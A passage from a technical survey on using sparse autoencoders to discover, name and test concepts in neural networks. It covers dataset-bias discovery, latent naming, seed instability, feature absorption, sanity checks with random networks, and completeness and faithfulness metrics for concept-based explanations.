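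For speeches in the US Congress from 2005 to 2007, the researchers also produced a longer list of 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. A classic list of 300 phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding the 33 significant hypotheses raised it to 0.74. Some of the hypotheses have little to do with political views. In the shorter list, one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so this probably reflects who was managing the proceedings.

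HypotheSAEs had a smaller advantage, or none, in other tests. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did, although some of its hypotheses nearly restated the rating. HypotheSAEs recovered the known topics of congressional bills only slightly better than BERTopic did (0.67 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Testing many automatically generated concepts also brings back the problem of false discoveries. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to search for hypotheses in economic research, and therefore applies statistical methods for testing many hypotheses at once.

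### Does the distinction hold?

The distinction fits the main results, but it doesn't fully separate the successes from the failures. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to look for unknown problems in datasets. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The discovery of this unknown concept exposed a flaw in the data: the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. But when the researchers ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million fragments of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so an analyst could have found the flaw without an autoencoder.

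They found something similar in a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent's output conflicted with many of the labels, and those sentences often turned out to be ungrammatical after all. An ordinary classifier revealed the same problem, but the latent was considerably more accurate on sentences whose labels were overturned by a vote of three language models. This is probably because the classifier was trained on the wrong labels, while the latent's direction was learned without labels.

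In both cases the researchers first noticed the problem through a latent, so they already knew what to look for when they tried the ordinary classifier. A classifier also gives only one direction, which may mix several cues or mostly reflect the strongest, while an autoencoder can separate them. This advantage should grow with the number of unexpected cues in a dataset, but we can't test that with two examples that have one main cue each.

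The evidence for discovery also comes partly from the people arguing for it, since the same five researchers wrote *Position* and developed HypotheSAEs. Their other main example is independent work by Lindsey and colleagues, who studied a language model writing a rhyming couplet. They found that a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the line ending in that word. Experiments that changed the activations supported the view that the model was planning the rhyme. The study used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, and it is closer to explaining a network than the work on headlines, because it concerns what a network represents and does.

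Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that autoencoders may also be useful for known concepts. When choosing a vocabulary, it matters more whether a later test can catch the autoencoder's mistakes. A test can reject a false candidate, but it can't reveal a concept that has no latent, so finding some unknown concepts isn't evidence that the list is complete.

### Turning latents into candidates

A latent that helps rebuild activations may not affect the network's decision. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) shows that an autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents is equivalent to a simplified topic model, a statistical model that describes each document as a mixture of a few themes. On this view, latents describe what varies in the data, and further tests are needed to find which variations the rest of the network uses.

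The decoder directions make such a test fairly easy. If g_k is the part of the network that turns activations into the score for class k, the approximate effect of latent j on that score is

effect = z_j · (∇g_k(h) · d_j)

This is the gradient-times-input score described earlier, applied to a latent. One backward pass gives the gradient for an input, and multiplying it by the decoder matrix gives the effects of all latents at once. A researcher can therefore rank thousands of latents without naming any of them, then describe only those near the top.

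For the earlier face with activations (3, 4), the combined latent for gray hair and glasses had an activation of 5. If the score for "old" rises by 4 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 3 for each unit of the second, that latent's effect is 5·(4·0.6 − 3·0.8) = 0. Another face has activations (1, 0), so its gray-hair latent has an activation of only 1 but an effect of 4. Ranking by activation would therefore put the combined latent first, even though gray hair has the larger effect.

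The combined latent's effect is zero because the effects of gray hair and glasses on the score cancel. A latent that mixes concepts can therefore look unimportant even though the individual concepts matter. As with the scores discussed earlier, averaging absolute sizes stops effects on different inputs from cancelling, and a latent's largest effects can reveal a rare cue.

The highest-ranked latents still need a direct test, since the gradient describes only small changes. The researcher can set a latent to a new value a and run the rest of the network. Because rebuilding alone changes the activations, Jørgensen and Hansen add the error h − ĥ back after the edit, so that the result is

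h + (a − z_j)d_j

Setting a = 0 removes the latent's contribution and leaves everything else unchanged. The error may also contain something important. The text autoencoder in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* captured 78.5 percent of the variation in the embeddings. If a network relied on something in the remaining 21.5 percent, no ranking of latents would find it. Replacing h with ĥ and counting how many predictions change gives a first indication of how much the network relies on what the autoencoder misses.

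A researcher can also rank latents with the selection step in HypotheSAEs, replacing clicks with the network's output and keeping the latents that best predict it. This doesn't require gradients but, like AnyBottle's selection, it finds only correlations. Movva and colleagues trained their autoencoder on embeddings from a general-purpose model, but someone explaining a particular classifier should train one on that classifier's activations. Otherwise, the latents may include properties that the classifier can't detect and omit some that it can.

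### Unexpected cues in image datasets

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) use latents to look for accidental patterns in labelled images. Using an L1 penalty, they trained an autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of patches from ImageNet photographs. The autoencoder had many times more latents than each embedding had dimensions. GPT-4o described each latent from the images that activated it most, but the procedure that sorts the latents doesn't use the descriptions.

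For each class, the method first separates latents that are essential for recognising the class from those that only accompany it. It covers the patches where a latent is active and measures how far the image's similarity to the class name falls. It then shows only those patches and measures how much similarity remains:

necessity = similarity of the full image / similarity without the latent's patches

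sufficiency = similarity of the latent's patches alone / similarity of the full image

The method averages each ratio over the images of the class, then averages the two results. Suppose a photograph of a sea turtle has a similarity of 0.30. Covering the shell lowers it to 0.20, and the shell alone gives 0.24, so the shell scores (1.5 + 0.8)/2 = 1.15. If covering the beach lowers the similarity only to 0.29 and the beach alone gives 0.15, the beach scores about 0.77. The method treats latents that score well above the average for the class as part of the class, and the others as context. It reports a context latent as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean.

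About 75 percent of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback sea turtles were taken on beaches and only 15 percent underwater. The method also found patterns missing from the datasets' annotations. Necklaces often appeared with mannequins, images of bridegrooms often had an East Asian cultural setting, and ice rinks in a collection of scenes were associated with New York City. On average, it found 2.45 such biases per class.

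Choi and Lim also tested the method on datasets with known biases. They took the ten test images that most strongly activated each suspected latent and counted how many showed the planted cue. All ten did for bird backgrounds and for a bias in CelebA, but two earlier methods did equally well. On NICO++, a harder dataset, 72.9 to 74.0 percent of the images showed the cue, compared with 60.0 to 66.7 percent for the best earlier method. The earlier methods train a classifier and study its mistakes, so they can miss a bias if the test images contain no exceptions to it.

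The autoencoder also recognised known attributes better than two captioning models. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the better captioning model. This is compatible with the results on the 113 tasks, because Choi and Lim used labelled images to pick the best latent for each attribute but didn't compare it with a classifier trained on the same embeddings and labels.

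ConceptScope finds biases in a dataset, but a classifier trained on that dataset may not have learned them. ConceptScope's necessity and sufficiency scores measure CLIP's response, and whether it labels a concept as a bias depends on how strongly the concept activates. If CLIP relies heavily on a background, that background can score high enough to count as part of the class, and ConceptScope would then fail to report one of the strongest shortcuts.

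To test whether the biases affect classifiers, Choi and Lim grouped test images by how strongly they showed the essential concepts and the biases, then ran 34 ImageNet-trained classifiers on them. Accuracy was highest when both were strong, lower when only the essential concepts were strong, and lowest when both were weak. The classifiers may therefore rely partly on the biases, but photographs without the usual background may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as an unusual angle. Changing only the background would distinguish between these explanations.

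### Bottlenecks from sparse decomposition

Gong and colleagues (2026) build a complete vocabulary from the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's image embeddings. They collect the images that activate each latent most. One language model describes those images, and another turns the descriptions into candidate concepts and scores them. The researchers discard the low-scoring candidates and choose a smaller set that rebuilds the image embeddings with as little error as possible. At each step they add the concept that reduces the error most, skipping any whose direction is already a combination of the chosen ones.

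The model then describes each image embedding I as a weighted sum of a few concepts' text embeddings c_j, plus a remainder ε:

I = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_m c_m + ε

Most of the weights w_j are zero. The model discards ε, so the final linear layer receives only information that the concepts can express. If that layer has weights v_k for class k, concept j adds w_j(v_k · c_j) to the score for that class. These contributions plus a constant equal the score exactly.

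Across 11 image datasets, the bottleneck model averaged 86.97 percent accuracy, compared with 87.38 percent for a linear classifier on the full embeddings. With LaBo's concepts from GPT-3, accuracy was 85.72 percent. In tests on three of the datasets, accuracy rose little beyond 300 concepts. With the same selection procedure, concepts from latents gave higher accuracy than those from a language model or a dictionary. Accuracy fell when the latents came from a different image encoder, which supports using the activations of the network being explained.

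These results are good evidence that the vocabulary preserves what CLIP represents, but weaker evidence that it explains an existing classifier. The researchers choose concepts by how well they rebuild embeddings, not outputs, and then train a new final layer. High accuracy with hundreds of concepts is also little evidence that the concepts are meaningful, since random words can achieve it too. In a survey, 39 volunteers rated the explanations more highly than those based on concepts that a language model had written without seeing the images. The volunteers judged whether the concepts were visible and plausibly related to the class, not whether the network used them.

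The scoring step also removes much of what makes latents useful for an audit. Gong and colleagues tell the language model to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help distinguish the classes and are not shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background. This is reasonable for building a classifier whose explanations should make sense. But if the autoencoder found the palm trees that another classifier associated with oxen, the filter would probably discard them. An auditor would need to leave out that instruction and rank the latents by their effect on the output before anyone judges whether the classifier should rely on them.

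## Naming discovered features and checking that they are reliable

Even a latent with a large effect on a network's output needs a name before it can be added to the vocabulary used in explanations, because readers can't tell what "latent 4,217" represents. Researchers either have a language model describe the examples that activate the latent or find the word whose embedding is closest to the latent's direction.

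### Describing a latent from its examples

The model that describes a latent needs weak examples as well as strong ones. If a latent for water responds most strongly to breaking waves, a model that sees only its top ten images will probably write "waves". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore sorts documents by the latent's highest activation in each one and samples from every level, including documents where the latent is inactive. It crops each document to a short passage around the strongest activation and marks every word or word fragment that reaches more than 10 percent of the latent's maximum. A Gemini model then writes a description of at most 20 words.

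The next step is to test the description on new texts. A language model reads the description and predicts which texts activate the latent. The usual score, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines it, is the share of correct predictions:

score = (1/M) Σ I[ŷ_m = y_m]

Here M is the number of texts, y_m is 1 if text m activates the latent and 0 if it doesn't, ŷ_m is the prediction, and I is 1 when y_m and ŷ_m agree. The text-detector study uses a stricter version, in which a judge guesses the activation level of each of 50 documents and the score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true levels.

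A score also depends on which inactive texts are in the test. Suppose a latent responds to gray hair but its description says "hair". With 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones, of which two mention hair, the judge gets 98 of 100 right. If all the inactive texts are about brown hair, it gets only 50 right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes such harder cases by choosing texts where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. It also has two language models from different companies test each other's descriptions, so a quirk of one model is less likely to affect both the writing and the testing of a description.

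This way of naming needs no fixed list of words, but the examples usually have several things in common, and the describing model's tendencies affect which ones it mentions. A language model shown the tagged X-rays from the bone-age experiment might describe a latent for the tag as "hand of a young child", because all the X-rays came from children. That description would pass the test on images from the same collection.

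### Looking up the nearest word

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, skip the description. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings, so each latent's decoder vector p lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share. They then passed the 20,000 most frequent English words through CLIP's text encoder T and gave each latent the word v with the highest

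cos(p, T(v))

The names include "turquoise", "fog" and "asleep", and the "asleep" latent responded to sleeping animals of different species. The known gap between image and text embeddings hardly changes which word ranks first, because it shifts the similarity of every word by roughly the same amount.

For a user study, the researchers sampled latents whose best word was a close, middling or poor match. Participants judged whether the images that most activated a latent had something in common and, if so, whether the name fitted. The latents were more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, but consistency fell as the match with the word got worse. Some poorly matched latents had no recognisable meaning, while others were consistent but had the wrong name.

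Latents get wrong names partly because the list of candidate names lacks better ones. Two latents were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added those two phrases to the list, each latent got the right one. When they removed "bridge" instead, the latents were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with well-known bridges of each kind. The procedure always picks the nearest word, so it assigns a name even when none is suitable, unless someone sets a minimum similarity.

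The second method therefore reintroduces a predefined word list, with the weaknesses of the caption lists discussed earlier. The list does less harm here than in methods that start from words, where nothing shows that a concept is missing. The latent exists whether or not the list has a word for it, a poor match is a sign that the right word may be missing, and adding a word later doesn't require retraining the autoencoder.

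The names can be accurate enough to guide changes to a model. Rao and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on photographs that showed every landbird against land and every waterbird against water. They then kept only the concepts related to birds. Accuracy rose from 57.5 to 71.3 percent on waterbirds photographed on land, and from 71.3 to 86.6 percent on landbirds photographed on water. Removing the bird concepts instead lowered both accuracies to below 29 percent. The names evidently distinguished birds from backgrounds fairly well, although a person still had to decide which concepts counted as bird concepts.

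### Comparing latents with human annotations

A description test checks whether a name fits a latent, but not how many of the concepts people recognise have a latent at all. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this coverage in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using the 312 attributes of the CUB bird photographs and the 80 object categories of COCO. They trained four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions.

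For each annotated concept, the procedure looks for up to three latents that together are active on the images showing that concept. It picks the best single latent, sets aside the images that latent covers, and looks for another to cover the rest. It stops early if adding a latent doesn't improve the F1 score. Suppose ten birds have striped bellies. One latent is active on six of them and on nothing else, which gives an F1 of 0.75. A second is active on the other four and on one plain bird. Together they cover all ten with one false positive, which raises F1 to 0.95.

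A larger autoencoder has more chances of a lucky match, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They also test the matches on edited images. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. This gave 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The score is

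Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in the latents matched to the added attribute, counted as 1 if they switch on and −1 if they switch off, and Δ_rem is the same for the attribute removed. If the "spotted" latents switch on in 40 percent of pairs and the "solid" latents switch off in 30 percent, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where nothing is added.

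Trained autoencoders clearly beat untrained ones on both measures, and the editing score of the untrained ones was close to zero. Three existing measures of interpretability were worse at distinguishing trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and one of them was higher for an untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Groups of latents matched the annotations better than single latents for every type of autoencoder, which suggests that a named concept often needs more than one latent. With up to 20 latents allowed for each bird attribute, half the attributes needed five or fewer.

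All the autoencoders scored well below a linear classifier trained on the labels, so much of the embeddings' information about these concepts had no matching latents. On the scenes, one type with 2,048 latents beat its untrained counterpart by only 0.40 in F1. Adding latents didn't reliably help. On CLIP's bird embeddings, the Top-K autoencoder's matches improved up to 2,048 latents, but its editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. The extra matches were presumably with things that accompany an attribute rather than the attribute itself. Klotz and colleagues recommend autoencoders of moderate size.

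The concepts that the autoencoders missed show several different problems:

- **Purple underparts.** None of the four images that most activated the matched latents showed them. Very few birds in the collection have purple underparts, so the autoencoder had little to learn from.
- **Orange upperparts.** Three of the four images showed orange on the bird's underside. The latents had captured the colour but not its place.
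- **Sports ball.** All four images were about tennis, but one had no visible ball. The latent seems to represent tennis.
- **Striped breast.** The images did show stripes, but some of the labels were wrong.

The editing test has errors of its own. When the researchers rechecked a sample of bird edits that had passed their automatic filter, they rejected 10.7 percent. Latents matched to attributes that the generator was supposed to leave alone also changed in about 21 percent of cases for birds and 12 percent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this rate of change low, but one case in five is a lot for a test of whether latents respond selectively.

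The benchmark also can't measure whether an autoencoder finds concepts that the annotators never thought of, which is the main reason for using one. A latent that matches no annotation may be such a concept, or it may be noise. The researchers suspect that some of these latents represent backgrounds or low-level visual properties, which is where an unexpected shortcut would be.

### Different seeds give different latents

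Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can lead to different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Autoencoders with about 131,000 latents shared only 30 percent of them. Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in three language models, and it was worse for Top-K autoencoders than for those with an L1 penalty. An earlier post by EleutherAI, their research group, had reported an overlap of about 53 percent between two Top-K autoencoders. Narrower autoencoders overlapped more, and many of the latents without a counterpart were interpretable.

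Researchers count shared latents by comparing decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose, pairs the latents of two autoencoders one to one. Its strict criterion counts a pair as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both produce that pair, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each case.

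A second run could therefore propose different candidates for the vocabulary, much as a second request to GPT-3 produced a different concept list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way, but that nobody should treat its latents as a complete list of what the network uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar direction. The average was about 75 percent of those runs, but most latents reappeared in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none.

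Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's next-word predictions than removing stable ones. This was true even though the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents, to make up for their being active on only 0.18 percent of text positions, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. The word "substring" also appeared in 38.9 percent of the descriptions of unstable latents, but in only 11.3 percent of those for stable latents.

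Unstable latents are not pure noise, because those from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, though each run divides it differently. Suppose one run has latents along three perpendicular axes and another has a latent pointing equally between them. That latent's cosine similarity to each axis is only 0.58, so it counts as missing from the first run, even though a combination of the first run's latents reproduces it exactly.

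This is reassuring about common concepts but less so for an audit, because a rare cue such as the hospital tag would also have a small average effect. Gerasimov and colleagues pool latents from several runs and keep those that reappear most often, and the resulting autoencoder reconstructs activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. An auditor could keep the rare latents in the pool too and test their effect on the output.

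Other variants make training more stable. Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, tie each direction to representative points derived from the data, so the random starting weights influence the result less and the choice of data influences it more. A direction that recurs in every run can still mix two concepts. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) instead learns one set of directions shared by three vision models, plus a private set for each. The shared set explained 54 percent of the variation in the models' activations, and adding the private sets raised this to 60 percent. Concepts that several networks share are unlikely to be accidents of one training run, but a shortcut that only the audited network uses would appear in that network's private set, if it appears at all.

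### Splitting and absorption

A single autoencoder can also spread one concept across several latents. In splitting, several narrow latents replace one broad latent. In absorption, the broad latent remains but does not activate on some inputs where it should, because a more specific latent activates on them instead.

Training for sparsity makes absorption more likely because, as in the earlier example of gray hair and glasses, activating one combined latent is sparser than activating two separate ones. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn a latent for the word "short" that also represents its first letter, and the latent for words beginning with S doesn't activate on "short".

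*A is for Absorption* (2024) tested this with first letters because the right answer is always known. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), a linear probe first finds the direction for a letter. A second probe selects the latents that best detect the letter, and the researchers count the cases in which those latents fail. They treat a letter as split if adding another latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. In a large set of published autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, latents that seemed to track a letter varied widely in how many cases they missed and how many false positives they gave. None did as well as the linear probe. Changing the size and sparsity of the autoencoder reduced absorption but didn't remove it.

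Absorption is the more dangerous fault in a vocabulary because the latent's name looks right. If a latent for gray hair does not activate on gray-haired men with beards, its importance score will leave those men out. If they make up 3 percent of the examples, the omission will barely change the result of a description test.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting is a temporary effect of autoencoder size. They assume that a network builds each representation from a few basic features, and prove that under certain conditions larger autoencoders recover more of these features, starting with the most common. A broad concept that disappears as the autoencoder grows should therefore return in a still larger one.

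Autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents were trained on the embeddings of two language models. About 70 percent of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. For principal components, an older way of finding directions, the figure was never above 15 percent. The next table follows the latent that best detected inputs beginning with "a". It gives the share of inputs with each two-letter beginning that activated this latent.

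| Number of latents | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | "ah" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% | 100% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the cases, and each had absorbed part of the direction for "a". At the largest size, the broad latent returned alongside the specific ones. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller autoencoders 128 active latents per input, the same number as the largest, instead of 32. An overly strict limit on active latents may therefore cause more splitting than an overly small autoencoder.

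This advice to train larger autoencoders seems to conflict with Klotz and colleagues' finding that moderate sizes are best. The amount of data may explain the difference. Peng and colleagues trained on 90 million texts, whereas on the bird photographs, two of the four types of autoencoder got worse at rebuilding new embeddings as they grew, a sign of overfitting. Someone with a few thousand medical scans is closer to the bird photograph case.

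One version of the Matryoshka autoencoder divides its latents into nested groups, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself. The latents in the smallest group have to stay general because that group must work without the more specific latents in the larger ones. A second version instead nests the groups by the number of active latents.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared both versions with four other types of autoencoder on image embeddings. For most types, they placed latent A above latent B if A was usually active whenever B was. An ordinary Top-K autoencoder already produced sensible groups, but only 80 of the 2,120 latents in its hierarchy were at the third level or deeper, compared with 2 of 1,012 for the version with nested groups and 1,147 of 3,341 for the version with nested activity.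 A type with a built-in hierarchy did not produce a more meaningful one, because its lower latents were generally no more specific than those above them.

Both Matryoshka versions reduced ordinary absorption but left a milder form, in which the general latent weakens, without turning off, as the specific one gets stronger. If the activation of "bird" falls from 3 to 1 in the clearest pictures of roosters, a score that multiplies activation by gradient will give "bird" a third of its proper importance in those pictures. Matryoshka autoencoders also scored lower than the other types on the edited scenes of Klotz and colleagues. They are a reasonable choice when a vocabulary needs general concepts, but their latents need the same checks as any others.

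One hierarchy in the study grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables under a single concept, "pool". CLIP learned from captions, so the word's multiple meanings in English had shaped its representation before the autoencoder was trained.

### Readable latents from random networks

An understandable latent is weak evidence that the network has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights also produce latents with plausible descriptions. This is probably because even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for that word. Such a latent is easy to describe, but it reflects the text rather than anything the model learned.

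*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the encoder stayed at its random starting values, so the inputs that activated each latent were determined by chance. When 200 latents were sampled for each type of autoencoder, roughly 30 percent of those with the frozen encoder still scored above 0.7 on the description test. Someone who builds a concept vocabulary by accepting every latent above 0.7 would therefore include many of these.

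Both controls are easy to add to a naming procedure. Running the same steps on a randomised network and on a partly random autoencoder shows what scores a name can reach without any learning, and a useful score has to be higher. The controls matter less for a latent that has also passed a test of its effect on the output, because the trained network can still use a concept that comes from the structure of the data.

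### How far discovery escapes preconceptions

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of expected concepts, but people and their data still influence the result at every stage:

| Stage | What someone has to choose | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training the network | Images and captions | Billiards tables join swimming pools |
| Training the autoencoder | Inputs and layer | Purple underparts are too rare to get a latent |
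| Setting it up | Size, sparsity and seed | The latent for "a" loses most of its cases |
| Deciding which latents to name | A score and a cut-off | A rare cue has too small an average effect |
| Showing examples | Strong ones only, or weak ones too | Water becomes "waves" |
| Giving a name | A language model or a word list | A bridge becomes "prague" |
| Testing the name | Inactive examples and a pass mark | "Hair" passes for gray hair |
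| Filtering | What counts as a proper concept | A rule against shortcuts removes the palm trees |

The early stages depend mostly on data and settings. Mistakes there are hard to notice because a concept without a latent leaves nothing to examine. Expectations about what should matter return mainly in the last stages, where mistakes are easier to fix because someone else can look at a latent's examples and give it a better name.

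A latent with a large effect on the output is therefore worth keeping even if no description passes the test. A vocabulary can list it as unnamed, with its strongest and weakest examples. The formal definition of a concept allows this, and a reader who sees that an unnamed property often changes the output knows which property to investigate.

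## Testing whether the finished vocabulary is enough

A vocabulary can omit something the network relies on even if every concept in it has a good name and a real effect on the output. To look for such gaps, researchers try to recover the network's outputs from the concepts alone. They can also plant a cue in the training data and see whether the selection procedure finds it, or ask people to predict the network's outputs using the concepts.

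### Measuring completeness

Completeness is how well the vocabulary's concepts, without any other information, can reproduce the network's outputs. Yeh and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020. They trained a small network to turn an image's concept values back into activations, ran the rest of the original network on the result, and computed

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

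Suppose a network sorts images into ten equally common classes with 90 percent accuracy, and the version that uses only the concepts reaches 74 percent. Random guessing would reach 10 percent, so the completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8. Completeness measures whether the listed concepts are enough, while the size test described earlier erases all of them to check whether the network needs them.

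Because the formula uses the correct labels, it can give a perfect score to concepts that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. If both versions are right 90 percent of the time but make their mistakes on different images, the completeness is 1 although they disagree on 20 percent of the images. Kůr and colleagues avoid this by comparing the outputs themselves. Their approach needs a decoder, which rebuilds the network's activations from the concept values. It relates three errors, each calculated by squaring the differences, averaging them over the inputs and taking the square root:

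- Reconstruction error is the difference between the original and the rebuilt activations.
- Fidelity error is the difference between the network's outputs and those it gives when it continues from the rebuilt activations.
- Completeness error is the smallest difference that any function of the concept values could achieve.

These errors satisfy

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

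L is the Lipschitz constant of g, the part of the network after the cut. It limits how much g can magnify a difference between two sets of activations, and the right-hand inequality follows from this limit. The left-hand inequality holds because rebuilding the activations from the concept values and then applying g is one function of those values, and the best such function can't do worse than it.

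For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the network's score is 4h₁ + 3h₂. For such a weighted sum, L is the length of the weight vector, √(4² + 3²) = 5. The vocabulary has one concept, whose value is h₁, and the decoder always sets h₂ to 0.

| Activations | Network's score | Rebuilt activations | Score from these | Best guess from the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | −3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
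| (0, 1) | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 13 | (1, 0) | 4 | 16 |
| (1, 5) | 19 | (1, 0) | 4 | 16 |

The reconstruction error is √((1 + 1 + 9 + 25)/4) = 3, so the bound is 5 × 3 = 15. The fidelity error is √((9 + 9 + 81 + 225)/4) = 9. The best guesses are each off by 3, so the completeness error is 3. This is much lower than the bound because h₂ tends to be high when h₁ is, a pattern that the best function can use but this decoder can't.

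### Loose bounds and flexible predictors

A small reconstruction error guarantees that a vocabulary is nearly complete, but a large one is only weak evidence that it is incomplete. Activations contain much information that doesn't affect the network's output. A short vocabulary chosen for importance omits this information by design, so it can have a large reconstruction error and still be nearly complete.

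Kůr and colleagues measured how loose the bound was on their 50-layer image classifier, using five methods and 5 to 50 concepts. Just before the last layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound, and one stage earlier it was about a tenth. The rebuilding errors lay mostly in directions that barely affect the last layer's output. At the earlier stage, errors at different positions in the image also partly cancelled out.

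The gap can be much wider in other settings. For a decoder with non-linear steps, the researchers also bounded the difference between the network's score and the sum of the concepts' importance scores. The bound was between 1,726 and 2,749, while the real difference was at most 0.4 percent of the bound. Cutting the network at an early layer can also widen the gap, because multiplying the constants of all the later layers gives a safe but possibly very high value of L. For example, ten layers with a constant of 3 each would give 59,049.

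Anyone who can run the network can measure the fidelity error directly, with little more work than measuring the reconstruction error takes. The bound is more useful for justifying methods that learn concepts by rebuilding activations than for testing a finished vocabulary.

The completeness error has the opposite weakness, because it allows any function of the concept values, however complicated. Suppose the only concept in a vocabulary is the average brightness of a photograph, and no two of 10,000 photographs are equally bright. A function that looks up each brightness in a table and returns the network's output for that photograph has an error of zero, so brightness counts as a complete vocabulary for these photographs. The lookup table would fail on new images, but a flexible function can still recover a great deal from meaningless concepts, since random directions preserve most of the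 information in the activations.

A researcher therefore has to say what kind of function may turn concepts into outputs. The choice made little difference in the experiments of Kůr and colleagues, where fitting a new function, including one with non-linear steps, lowered the fidelity error by at most about 9 percent. In a different setting, the choice changed the result completely.

### How faithful discovered concepts are

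In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, Kumar and Ahuja compared three ways of computing outputs from an explanation. They used a classifier trained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in about 100 object classes. They built a perfect explanation from the classifier's last layer, using the direction of each weight vector as a concept and its length as the importance score. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally randomized the directions too. A sound test should give worse results at each step. The table shows how often the computed output and the network's output had the same top class.

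| How the output is computed | Perfect explanation | Random importance scores | Random scores and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained network rebuilds the activations, as in Yeh and colleagues' measure | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| The method's own decoder rebuilds the activations | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Importance scores times concept values, added up | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The trained network, which had about a million parameters, made random concepts look almost complete and the perfect explanation look nearly useless. When the researchers trained it with a different loss, it reached about 6 percent in all three cases. The second approach doesn't use importance scores, so it can't detect wrong ones.

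Kumar and Ahuja recommend the last approach, which they call Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. It calculates the score for class i as

ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢ_K v_K

where v₁ to v_K are the values of the K concepts that explain class i, and αᵢ₁ to αᵢ_K are their importance scores. A person reading the explanation could do the same sum. If recovering the output takes a million extra parameters, the explanation has left most of the work unexplained.

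SURF reports two errors. The first is the average absolute difference, over all classes, between the network's scores and those computed from the explanation. The second converts both sets of scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the second error is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. With random importance scores, the second error was 0.862 even though the top class matched the network's 97.5 percent of the time, so an explanation can agree on the top class and still have large errors in its probabilities.

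The researchers then tested seven methods that find concepts without labels, allowing each of them five concepts per class:

| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
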